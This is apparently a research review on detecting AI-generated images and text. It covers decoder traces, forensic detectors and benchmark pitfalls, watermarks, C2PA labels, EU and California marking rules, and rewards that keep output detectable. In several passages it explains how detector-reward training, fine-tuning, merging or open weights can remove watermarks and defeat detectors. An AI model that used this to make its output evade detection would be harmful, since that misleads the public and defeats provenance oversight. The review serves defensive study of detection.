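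Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so an average that nearly doubled must have started not much above 50%, and it probably started below. People who score below chance can detect a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Participants in this study rated generated faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and as less distinctive, memorable and expressive. If they had taken a pleasant, regular face as a sign of a real person, training may have partly taught them to reverse that judgment.

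It is less clear that rating faces on the six qualities caused the gain. Participants also saw hundreds of labelled faces and might have learned to recognise other patterns in the generator's output. The researchers only "speculate" that attention to overall impressions explains the gain. Testing a group that saw the same labelled faces without rating them would help settle the question, as would testing participants on faces from a generator they had not seen in training.

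Amy Dawel, who led the study, argues that older advice to look for odd ears and double pupils fails because generators improve and fraudsters avoid pictures with obvious flaws (Macdonald, 2026, *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*). The new cues are supposed to last longer because they come from how generators learn. A generator draws on patterns common to many faces, so the faces it makes tend to look typical.

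Ordinary approval training gives some reason to agree. A single symmetrical face doesn't look wrong, so a rater who sees one pair at a time has no reason to mark it down. If raters like attractive faces, a general preference reward will lead the generator to produce more of them, which would strengthen the cue for anyone trained to use it. The glossy-picture example from the theory works the same way.

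A reward based on real photographs would instead push a generator away from average faces. Real faces vary more than generated ones, so a reward model that compared them could learn to penalize an excess of regular faces. Diffusion models don't have to keep producing average faces. Averageness is also a weak cue for catching someone who needs only one picture, because that person can ask for an uneven, memorable face or keep generating until one appears. It should be more useful against a network of fake accounts with hundreds of profile pictures.

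## What forensic detectors read, and whether it survives better generators

In latent diffusion models, the best-understood hidden traces come from the decoder. Training on human approval normally doesn't change the decoder, so these traces should survive it, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. Even so, most detectors trained on older generators miss nearly all pictures from the generators of 2025 and 2026.

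### Traces of the decoder and the camera

The decoder applies the same operations at every position as it turns codes into pixels, which leaves faint, regularly repeating patterns. Analysts look for them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves and measures the strength of each. Generated pictures often have unusually strong waves that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, according to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025). These waves stand out once software removes the visible content and leaves only the fine noise.

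The patterns vary with the type of generator. In *AdaptPrompt*, Jiang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those from ProGAN, from an older family of generators called GANs. ProGAN's spectrum had sharp peaks, while Stable Diffusion's had a broad excess of fine detail. Yet *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports peaks in diffusion pictures too and attributes them to the final decoding step. Jiang and colleagues averaged each frequency over all directions, which may have hidden weaker peaks.

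Real photographs provide the clearest evidence that the decoder is the source of the frequency traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes passing them through the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no denoising in between. The copies looked the same as the originals but had frequency traces like those of generated pictures. Photographs with more fine detail changed more (correlation 0.94).

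Detectors can also look for the faint pattern that tiny imperfections in a camera's sensor leave in every photograph it takes. An analyst can estimate this pattern from a camera's known photographs, then check whether the noise in a disputed picture matches it. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) cites a validation of this test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. Generated pictures lack such noise because they never passed through a sensor, as *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) points out. But its absence is weak evidence of a fake, because heavy processing can also remove it from a real photograph.

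### Why a second pass changes so little

The decoder's trace also shows in how a picture responds to copying. Let E be the encoder and D the decoder, so that a clean code z becomes the picture x = D(z). An analyst who has the same autoencoder can encode and decode this picture again:

1. The encoder turns x back into a code. The developer trained encoder and decoder to undo each other, so E(x) is close to z.
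2. The decoder turns E(x) into a picture. Its input is almost the same as the first time, so D(E(x)) is close to D(z), which is x.

The decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible pictures, because a code contains far fewer numbers than a picture. A photograph y was not made from a code, so it is almost certainly outside that fraction. Encoding and decoding it replaces it with a picture the decoder can produce, D(E(y)), which changes some of the fine detail. Similarly, rounding changes 3.7 to 4 but leaves 4 unchanged.

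The obvious test is to compare the pixels of the picture and its copy. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, shows why this is unreliable. A blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so it also survives copying well, and a pixel comparison almost always rated blurred photographs as more likely to be generated than the sharp originals. Pandey instead used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers φ. The score is

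s(x) = −log(1 − cos(φ(x), φ(D(E(x)))))

The cosine is 1 if the lists of numbers for the picture and its copy point in the same direction, so a high score means that copying changed little. When the numbers came from the network's middle layers, blurring a photograph no longer made it look generated.

### Each decoder leaves its own trace

Pandey tested the score on Synthbuster, a collection of pictures from nine generators in which each picture has a corresponding real photograph. For each generator, Pandey took 200 of its pictures and 200 photographs of the same size, and copied all 400 with each of eight autoencoders. The threshold allowed 5% of the photographs to be wrongly flagged.

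Each generator's exact decoder caught 94–100% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL, while near-identical versions caught only 7–42%. Stable Diffusion XL's official release includes two autoencoders with only slightly different weights. The one Pandey tried first caught 7% of the pictures, and the other caught all of them. Pandey identified the second version only after the planned test had failed, but chance can't explain a difference that large.

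The test is therefore excellent when the analyst has the right decoder but poor when the decoder is secret. No autoencoder in the set detected more than 8.5% of pictures from Adobe's Firefly when Pandey shrank the photographs to match the size of the Firefly pictures. But the decoder OpenAI released for DALL·E 3 detected only 34.5% of that generator's pictures, perhaps because it adds noise as it decodes and so can't reproduce its own output exactly. A company that keeps its decoder private could still run the test itself.

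Ordinary processing weakens the trace. Pandey also trained detectors on photographs and their autoencoder copies, without any generated pictures. On GenImage, a collection from older generators, the better of the two caught 87.5% of fakes at the 5% threshold, and SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated pictures, caught 85.3%. But Pandey's detectors lost 19–27 points after one resize followed by JPEG compression, or after a mild blur, while SimLBR lost at most 8. On Chameleon, a collection of pictures from the web, Pandey's two detectors caught 34% and 49% of the fakes, while SimLBR caught 84%. Social networks routinely resize and compress pictures, so the decoder's trace is most useful to someone who has the original file.

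Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. When Pandey added the scores of SimLBR and one of the new detectors, the share of Synthbuster fakes caught rose to 92%, from 80% with SimLBR alone.

### How a benchmark can pick the winner

Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on how researchers prepare the photographs. Synthbuster's photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than most of the generated pictures, so Pandey had to match their sizes. On the same generated pictures, the better new detector led SimLBR by 4.4 points when Pandey shrank the photographs, but trailed it by 9.7 points when Pandey cropped them.

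Chameleon has a cruder problem, because a detector could score almost perfectly on it by checking only each picture's width. All of its 14,863 real pictures are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. When Pandey gave the fakes the same dimensions as the real pictures, SimLBR's detection rate fell from 84% to 76%. Most of that drop came from the extra resizing and compression, so SimLBR had not relied much on the size difference, but a detector trained on similar data could.

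A before-and-after test of preference tuning therefore needs the same sizes and processing for the photographs and both sets of generated pictures. Otherwise, a shift of a few points may come from how the researchers prepared the files.

### Does the decoder's trace survive preference tuning?

Kim, Choi and Han (2026) note in *D2PO* that standard preference methods mostly change the denoising network. Their method leaves even that network unchanged and adjusts only the schedule and settings of the denoising steps. If the decoder stays the same, a tuned generator still outputs D(z) for some code z, so reconstructing the picture with that same decoder should still change it very little.

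This is an inference from how the systems work, and it could be wrong. Tuning might make the generator produce unusual codes that the encoder recovers less accurately. A developer can also change the decoder. *CSF* (2026), which studies how to recognize a model from its pictures, includes a version of Stable Diffusion 3 whose decoder alone was trained further. Pandey's results suggest that such a change would make the old decoder a poor test, though the new one would probably leave its own trace.

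A direct test would take pictures made before and after preference tuning, copy them with the exact decoder, and compare the scores. *CSF* includes versions of Stable Diffusion tuned with DPO, but it examines recurring patterns in what a model's pictures depict, not decoder traces.

Existing detectors may stop working even if the decoder trace survives. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors on Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, which both use the FLUX autoencoder. Detectors tuned on the REALIS collection did worse on these generators than on FLUX.1-dev, so they must respond partly to things other than the decoder. Z-Image's developers used a reward that includes how AI-generated a picture seems, which might contribute to the difficulty, but the three generators also differ in design and training data.

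The same reasoning applies to Effort, the held-out detector whose estimates rose when RealGen trained FLUX.1-dev on a detector reward. That training probably did not change the decoder, in which case Effort was responding mostly to other features. Effort was also weak on this generator family, with a balanced accuracy of only 68.6% on FLUX pictures in *Where Detectors Fail*.

### People and detectors look in different places

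The weak version of the claim assumes that people and software use at least partly different cues. The 2024 paper *Human vs. AI* offers some early evidence. Its 200 participants judged whether pictures were photographs or generated, and used a three-by-three grid to mark the areas that influenced them. The researchers compared these marks with the areas that most influenced one forensic detector. The correlation was about 0.2 both for areas that suggested a fake and for areas that suggested a photograph, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

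With nine squares per picture, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this test could easily have missed a moderate overlap. Stronger evidence that people and the detector use different cues is that people concentrated on distinct objects, while the detector responded mainly to edges and fine detail. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that people focus on human subjects, especially faces, and that their attention is most similar to that of detectors in pictures without people. If raters also concentrate on faces, preference tuning could improve the faces a great deal without affecting much of what a detector uses.

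People and the detector also disagreed about which generator's fakes were harder to catch. In *Human vs. AI*, half the fakes came from Stable Diffusion XL and half from Fooocus, a program the researchers set up with models tuned for photorealism. People caught 87% of the Stable Diffusion XL pictures but only 72% of the Fooocus ones. The detector caught all 40 Fooocus pictures and 36 of the 40 from Stable Diffusion XL at their original size. The weak version predicts this pattern, although the photorealism tuning did not use people's votes and the two programs differ in other ways. When the researchers shrank the Stable Diffusion XL pictures to the size that participants saw, the detector caught only five of the 40.

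### Old detectors on new generators

Detectors have repeatedly failed when the type of generator changed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how detectors moved from looking for traces of enlargement, to reconstructing the picture, to using features learned by large vision networks. It warns that each method can depend on which generator made the picture. Jiang and colleagues found that a well-known detector trained on ProGAN was right only 57% of the time on diffusion models and 52% on commercial tools, because it had learned what GAN pictures look like and classified everything else as real. Their own detector, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged 93% across GANs, diffusion models and the commercial tools Midjourney v5, Firefly and DALL·E 3.

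Those commercial tools are now old. For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected pictures from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and matched them with an equal number of real pictures on similar subjects. They tested 15 detectors as released, then retrained them on 12,660 pictures, or about 240 fakes per generator. The last column shows how the retrained detectors did on DailyBench, a different collection. All figures are percentages.

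| Detector | Fakes caught, as released | Real pictures flagged, as released | Fakes caught, retrained | Real pictures flagged, retrained | Accuracy on DailyBench, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1 | 0.7 | 88.2 | 13.9 | 52.3 |
| LTD | 3.7 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 23.6 | 51.9 |
| UnivFD | 50.9 | 45.2 | 79.2 | 22.1 | 52.9 |
| Effort | 9.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 | 34.7 | 53.3 |
| SAFE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 40.5 | 51.1 |

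As released, AIDE classified nearly every picture as real. Lowering its threshold would not have helped, because its scores separated fakes from real pictures no better than chance. After a small amount of retraining, it caught 88% of the fakes, so the new generators had left traces that AIDE could learn. SAFE improved much less with the same retraining, so the detector's design matters too.

The retrained detectors worked well only on other pictures from the collection used to retrain them. On DailyBench, all five fell close to chance, often because they flagged real pictures as fake. LTD caught 94% of the fakes but also flagged 90% of the real pictures. It had apparently learned what the real pictures in AIGI-26 look like and mistook other kinds for fakes. Ding and colleagues' detector, MAFDNet, scored highest on DailyBench, at 70%. On Treasure-37, a set drawn from the benchmark in *Fleet*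 (2026), it scored 68%, and the five detectors in the table scored between 56% and 66%.

MAFDNet's average precision on pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 was 99.9%, although people in Tan and colleagues' test caught only about half of that generator's fakes. But Ding and colleagues took their GPT-Image-1.5 pictures from an existing benchmark for complicated prompts, so the pictures' subjects or the way the files were made may have helped the detector.

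### Training detectors on hard examples

Better training pictures can help a detector recognise fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. PROBE, the method in *Where Detectors Fail*, uses a detector's output to steer an older generator towards plausible pictures that the detector misclassifies as real. The researchers then retrain the detector with those pictures labelled as fake. Across seven collections, this raised a simple detector's average balanced accuracy from 63.5% to 78.1%, and a stronger one's from 87.4% to 93.9%.

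The difficulty of the examples mattered more than their number. On five of the collections, adding ordinary pictures from the same generator raised the simple detector's accuracy by 4.6 points, while adding PROBE's raised it by 13.1. RealGen left open whether training against a detector removes the traces or only changes them. PROBE's pictures had got past the detector, yet what it learned from them applied to other generators. Training on them as labelled fakes would not have helped if they had been indistinguishable from photographs. However, PROBE kept its pictures close to the original generator's output, and RealGen's longer training for realism may have removed more of the traces. The stronger detector also reached only 67% on FLUX pictures, even after training on the hard examples.

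*Where Detectors Fail* also comes close to a before-and-after test. It compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Realistic Vision, a version tuned on high-quality pictures to look more photographic, using the same prompts, random seeds and sampling settings. Most existing detectors did much worse on the tuned version than on the original, where they had done well, while the PROBE detector did well on both. The tuning evidently disrupted the cues that most detectors used but left others that a better-trained detector could find. Realistic Vision learned from selected pictures rather than from votes, so preference tuning might have different effects. The decoder also isn't listed among the settings kept the same, and Pandey's results show that even a small change to it can matter a lot.

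### Pictures in circulation

Detectors do much worse in tests on pictures people encounter online. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) draws on Community Notes, in which users of X add corrections to misleading posts. It compares 10,866 pictures labelled AI-generated with as many real pictures that had misleading captions. RINE, a specialized detector, caught 75% of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. B-Free, another such detector, fell from 71% to 42%. Their false-positive rates stayed fairly steady, averaging 31% for RINE and 28% for B-Free.

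It's unclear how much of the decline is due to better generators, because the pictures' subjects and processing may also have changed. The sample includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so detection rates could be higher or lower for unnoticed fakes.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test built from 600 generated or edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each label. The ten specialized visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models did better, catching 52% and flagging 6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. On 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of all the systems answered "real".

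B-Free wrongly flagged 3% of the photographs in this test, compared with 28% in the Community Notes study. Yu and colleagues chose photographs with clear credits, while the Community Notes pictures came from social media posts and had probably been copied and compressed more. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the photographs tested.

The general-purpose models' lead does not show that they are better at finding hidden traces. Kimi K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 fakes to remove the surrounding post, which could include a caption or a watermark, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 62% to 34%. Many of the fakes were also small edits to real photographs, and detecting those may require different cues than detecting fully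 generated pictures.

Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use for screening. If 1% of pictures were fake, only 28% of those Gemini flagged would be fake. For a detector with the visual detectors' average error rates, the figure would be only about 2%.

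## Whether watermarks and provenance labels survive

A watermark detector can find only pictures that somebody marked, but it looks for a known signal, so it can make far fewer mistakes than a forensic detector. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-O, a watermark that Google offers to its partners. Their detector found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures after ordinary editing, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of pictures carried the mark, about 91% of the pictures the detector flagged would be marked. The corresponding figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had to recognize fakes without a mark, was 28%.

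Whether training on human approval could weaken a watermark depends mainly on where in the process the watermark is added. The training changes the generator's weights, so it might weaken a watermark stored in them, but it can't affect a watermark or label that the operator adds to the finished picture.

### Marks added to the finished picture

SynthID-Image, the system Google uses on its own products, adds its mark after generation. It consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder f makes slight changes to a picture x, and the decoder g judges whether a picture contains the mark. Training looks for the pair that minimizes the average of

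ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a random edit, such as compression or a crop, and ℓ is the penalty for a decoder error. The last part keeps d, the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, within the developer's limit, ε. Because the decoder is trained on edited pictures, the encoder has to learn changes that survive editing. After training, the developer sets the decoder's threshold to get the desired false-positive rate. The mark can also carry a short message, such as an identifier for the model that made the picture.

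By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Gowal and colleagues chose to add the mark after generation so that one detector would work for all of Google's generators, including future ones. Pictures from a newly tuned generator go through the same encoder.

The mark would probably survive even if raters saw the marked pictures and disliked them. If it lowered every portrait's score by half a point, four portraits that would have scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 would score 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. Their advantages in GRPO would stay the same, because GRPO only compares pictures within a group. DPO also compares pictures with each other, so a fault they all share cancels out.

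Gowal and colleagues found it hard to hide a mark in black-and-white pictures, logos and slow colour gradients. A generator trained on human approval of marked pictures might therefore learn to avoid plain backgrounds, where the mark shows. It couldn't learn to leave the mark out, because the encoder adds it after the generator has finished.

Approval is more likely to affect these marks through the company's own decisions. Developers compete on picture quality, and a stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see. Gowal and colleagues had people look for artifacts in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without a mark, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of eight watermarks. SynthID-O added the fewest visible artifacts, and StegaStamp, an older research method, added the most. A company that followed its users' votes would have good reason to reject or weaken a mark like StegaStamp.

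Automatic scores can miss this damage. Two of the watermarks, VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on standard measures of image quality but poorly with the raters. A reward model might miss the same damage, just as HPS missed malformed bodies.

### How well the marks survive editing

The SynthID team also measured robustness on 10,000 ordinary photographs with 30 kinds of edit. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that each detector identified, averaged over the strongest versions of the edits, with thresholds set for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

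| Watermark | Loss of quality, such as compression | Spatial edits, such as cropping | All edits, random strength | All edits, greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | 99.7 |
| WAM | >99.9 | 84.3 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | >99.9 | 67.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 25.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

Compression hardly affected any of these four marks, though it badly weakened the decoder traces in Pandey's tests. The marks differed much more in how well they survived spatial edits. StegaStamp's detector caught every picture after a loss of quality but only a quarter after a spatial edit, so a claim that a watermark is robust is of little use unless it lists the edits tested.

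SynthID-O's lead may be somewhat inflated. Its makers chose the edits used in the test and probably trained it on similar ones, whereas they say the developers of some rival methods left out rotations, flips or certain kinds of noise. The results are for the version offered to partners, and the one in Google's products may perform differently. Ordinary edits are also easier to survive than deliberate attacks, which have defeated many watermarking schemes. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible.

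### Marks set while the picture forms

An operator can also write a mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one such method, Tree-Ring, which puts ring-shaped patterns into the frequencies of that noise. To read the mark, the analyst runs the denoising process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. The analyst usually doesn't know the prompt, so *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses an empty one for this reverse run, with 25 steps in each direction.

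Other methods add the mark during the later steps. In *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025) steer the denoising with the detector of a watermark that is normally added after generation, so the finished picture already contains the mark. The generator does not need to be retrained.

Preference tuning can't delete these marks, because the operator adds them each time a picture is made. But it could make a mark in the starting noise harder to read. The reverse run requires a network that closely matches the one that made the picture, so an analyst who only had the untuned network would recover the noise less accurately. Using the tuned network should fix that. A loss of variety would be harder to fix. If tuning led the generator to return nearly the same portrait whatever noise it started from, the portrait would contain less information about the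 noise. Both effects are plausible, but apparently no one has tested them.

Gowal and colleagues point out that some marks of this kind reduce the variety between pictures, even though they leave the quality of each picture untouched. Checking for the marks also means running a diffusion model backwards, which takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect platforms to check pictures far more often than generators produce them.

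### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can instead train the generator to mark its own pictures. In *Stable Signature*, a method from 2023, the decoder that turns codes into pixels adds the mark. Preference tuning normally doesn't change the decoder, so the mark should survive it, as should the decoder's unintended traces.

*Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) puts the mark in a more exposed place, the denoising network. Its developers first train one network to write a mark and another to read it after simulated edits. They then freeze both and fine-tune the denoising network to reproduce the mark when the prompt contains special new words. The frozen reader recovers the message from the finished picture. But later preference tuning would change the same denoising network, so it could disturb the mark.

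In theory, if the reward doesn't respond to the mark, ideal penalized training leaves the mark as common as before among pictures that look the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked examples is a greater threat to the mark, because it teaches the generator to produce unmarked output.

The one available before-and-after test of preference tuning fits this prediction, although it used a language model. *SLIM* (2026) describes a mark that a model picks up from specially prepared training texts, and a statistical test for whether the mark is still there. Reinforcement learning on human preferences barely changed the test result for any of three marked texts. Fine-tuning on 200,000 further texts weakened the result, but all three marks stayed detectable. Three texts are a small sample, and the preference training may also have changed the model less than the fine-tuning did. There appears to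 be no such test on an image generator.

Fine-tuning does more damage in experiments with marks that appear throughout a language model's output:

- *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its mark could be detected in 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best results among the rival methods were 48% and 23%.
- *MarkTune* (2025) includes two models that learned their mark directly from a detection reward. After 1,500 steps of LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, the detection rates were 50% and 38%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

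Users often merge models, averaging their weights to combine their abilities, and this can also damage watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) calls the effect "surprisingly adverse" and presents the first method designed to withstand it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested earlier methods against fine-tuning, merging and weight compression in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), and concluded that they were not durable.

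Further training can also weaken a watermark unevenly. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes an earlier finding that after a language model is trained to follow instructions, its watermark can stay strong in general text but fade in its answers to instructions. If image generators behave the same way, tuning on portraits would weaken the watermark in portraits first, and a test on landscapes would miss the loss.

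### When the reward can detect the mark

A realism reward could damage a watermark in the generator's weights more than any amount of ordinary preference tuning. Some of the methods described earlier treat photographs as winners and the generator's own pictures as losers. If only the generator's pictures are marked, the mark perfectly distinguishes them from the photographs. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize the mark, even if people can't see it, and the generator would then score higher by dropping it. PortraitGen's reward is based on each picture's known origin, so it would carry this risk if the generated pictures were marked.

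A developer could avoid the problem by adding the same mark to the photographs before training, so that the mark no longer distinguishes real pictures from generated ones. Marked training pictures might also strengthen the mark, since *BitMark* (2025) found that image generators trained or fine-tuned on marked pictures reproduce the mark in their output.

Using a reward only to choose among finished outputs is much safer for the watermark. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that text watermarks often made models too cautious or too permissive. Generating two to four watermarked answers and picking the best one largely fixed this. The watermark was no harder to detect, because every candidate carried it.

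### Recognizing a tuned model without a mark

Analysts can sometimes identify a generator's origin even if nobody marked it. *CSF* does this by looking at what a model depicts when a prompt is open-ended. Given the prompt "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal", one model may tend to produce foxes and another big cats. The method generates 30 pictures for each of 42 such prompts. An image classifier sorts the pictures into categories, and the analyst finds the known base model with the most similar mix of categories.

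The researchers tried this on 13 modified generators derived from six base models. The DPO versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL both scored 0.977, the highest score possible with 42 prompts, which means every prompt pointed to the right base model. DreamShaper, which combines DPO with a blend of several tuned models, scored lowest at 0.659. That corresponds to 28 correct prompts out of 42, while guessing among six candidates would get about seven. The blending is more likely than DPO to have caused the low score, because the DPO versions of 2.1 and XL scored the maximum.

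Preference tuning changed the pictures' style. When the researchers compared captions of the pictures instead, a DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was grouped with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They attribute the better result to the oddness of their requests. Tuning data rarely contains requests that odd, they argue, so training has little effect on the model's output for them.

This kind of fingerprint can help a company show that someone is selling a modified copy of its model. A newspaper can't use it to check one suspicious photograph, because the method needs 1,260 pictures generated on request. Every generator in the main test came from one of the six candidates, so the scores don't show how often the method would wrongly match an outside model to one of them.

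### Signed labels

A provenance label is a record stored outside both the model's weights and the picture's pixels. A cryptographic signature ties the record to the picture, so anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since. Most such labels follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

Preference tuning can't affect the label, and a valid signature is much stronger evidence than any detector's score. But the label is stored in metadata, not in the image itself, so it is easily lost. Software often strips metadata by accident, as Gowal and colleagues note, and anyone can remove it on purpose. A screenshot doesn't preserve it. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. Labels and watermarks complement each other, because a watermark can survive a screenshot and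 a label can hold far more information.

### Who has to mark generated media

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their images, video, audio and text in machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four more months for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

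A code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that providers will in practice need at least two layers of marking for most media. IPTC, a news-industry standards body, says that for pictures these are signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and that only C2PA currently meets the code's metadata requirements. Providers must also offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that fact-checkers no longer need to try each company's tool in turn.

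Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duty in other ways and show that their measures are adequate. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. The published list did not include Midjourney or Alibaba, the company behind Qwen-Image.

Signing the code of practice doesn't guarantee that marks will last. The AI Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but IPTC says no existing technique meets all four criteria.

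California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, along with a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of generated media and hidden ones in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

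### The gap left by open weights

Most of these safeguards work only if whoever runs the model also runs the marking software. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the encoder that adds a mark, start from unmarked noise and attach no label. Only a mark in the weights is downloaded with the model, and the text experiments suggest that further fine-tuning or merging can weaken it. People who use open image generators routinely do both.

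European rules only partly address this. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training. The final version softened its requirements for model-level marking. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines only encourage model developers to add marks, because Article 50 covers AI systems and not the models inside them.

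A company that builds an image service on an open model must mark the service's output. It may rely on a mark that the model's developer built in, but must show that the mark works (Stephenson Harwood). It would therefore need to retest the mark after tuning the model on its users' votes. The law places far fewer demands on someone who runs the model at home, because its duty to disclose deepfakes exempts personal, non-professional use.

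California's amendment applies to distributors instead. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly provide ones that fail to add the required disclosures. This could encourage developers to build watermarking into the weights, but it can't remove the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

Open weights do help forensic analysts in one way. Because the decoder is public, they can use the exact decoder to run Pandey's copying test, which needs no watermark. But resizing and compression weaken that test, while a good watermark survives both.

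## Rewards that keep generated media detectable

The RealGen team rewarded its generator for output that detectors scored as real. A developer could instead reward a generator for output that detectors can easily identify as generated, alongside the usual reward for quality. The most thorough test of this idea so far uses text.

### A language model trained to be recognized

Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, call their method PUPPET. It uses a detector, which estimates the probability that a machine wrote an answer, and an evaluator, which scores how good the answer is. The language model writes five answers to each question. PUPPET standardizes both scores within the five, as GRPO does within a group of pictures, and adds the resulting z values with a weight α:

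S = α·z(detector) + (1 − α)·z(quality)

With α = 0.5 the two count equally. Suppose the five answers score as follows:

| Answer | Detector score | Quality | Combined score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 6 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.4 | 8 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 5 | −0.35 |
| D | 0.8 | 7 | +0.71 |
| E | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |

DPO then trains the model to prefer D over A. E is the easiest to detect and B is the best written, but D does well on both.

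Saito and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, separately for answering questions, summarizing news and writing essays for an English test. Their detector was a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019. On essays, its AUROC rose from 87.0% to 99.3%, and the essays' average grade from an AI judge rose from 6.77 to 7.19 out of 9. Training needed only a few thousand examples and one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

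They compared PUPPET with five text watermarks. The strongest, KGW, uses each word to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model favour one list for the next word. Its detector counts how many words come from the favoured lists. The table gives the share of generated texts that each method's detector caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Answers caught (%) | Summaries caught (%) | Essays caught (%) | Essay grade |
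|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.0 | 56.5 | 5.0 | 6.77 |
| KGW watermark | 75.8 | 83.5 | 98.5 | 6.75 |
| PUPPET | 99.5 | 96.5 | 75.5 | 7.19 |

KGW still did much better on essays. A stronger KGW watermark brought detection close to 100% on answers and summaries too, but their overlap with human-written references fell.

The 0.1% false-positive rate is less certain for PUPPET than for a watermark. The test had only 200 human essays, so a threshold set at 0.1% was in practice one that flagged none of them. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of essays would still flag none of 200 about one time in twenty. An analyst can calculate a watermark's false-positive rate from the randomness of its key, but has to measure a classifier's rate on real writing, and that rate may differ between groups of writers.

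### How much the detector matters

OpenAI's old classifier left a lot of room for improvement, but two other detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, already had an AUROC of 100% on the untuned model's essays. A company that only wanted to know whether a machine wrote an essay could have switched detectors instead of training the model.

The same problem affects a result about model size. Averaged over the three tasks, the OpenAI detector's AUROC on untuned Qwen3 models was 88.7% for the smallest, 81.2% for the middle-sized and 76.0% for the largest. PUPPET raised these figures to 97.1%, 94.1% and 97.4%, which removed most of the gap between sizes. But on essays from the untuned middle-sized model, the OpenAI detector reached 66.6%, while another classifier, FakeSpotAI, reached 98.9%. The decline with size may therefore be due more to the detector's age than to larger models leaving fewer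 traces.

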